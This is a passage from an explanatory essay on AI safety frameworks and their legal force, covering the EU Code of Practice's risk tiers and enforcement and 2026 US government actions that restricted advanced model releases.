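This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it could also discourage companies from promising much, because a developer is less likely to break a vague framework than a strict and specific one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the legal document applies the relevant parts. The GovAI commentary on Google's framework considers such a separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes that Google seems to have avoided it. With one document, readers at least don't have to work out which promises the law covers.

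The European Union goes further in its Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four dangers it names, mainly in terms of what a model can do. They must explain why they consider a given level of risk acceptable, and they must allow a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. Anthropic dropped the idea of such a margin in 2024, and the Code brings it back without a fixed number. If the risk is too high, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until the risk is acceptable.

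Under the EU system, companies again write the tiers and make the first decision, but a regulator can overrule them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act behind it applies to every provider of such models in the EU. The system's strictness will depend on whether the Commission challenges tiers that companies have set too high.

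The US government has acted more directly and with less explanation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said explicitly that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

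In these cases government officials made the decision and could stop a release within days, which neither California's law nor any company's outside reviewers can do. They didn't have to say what capability, actor or harm had led them to act. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers therefore can't tell in advance which results would lead the government to step in, and outsiders can't check whether it treats similar models alike.
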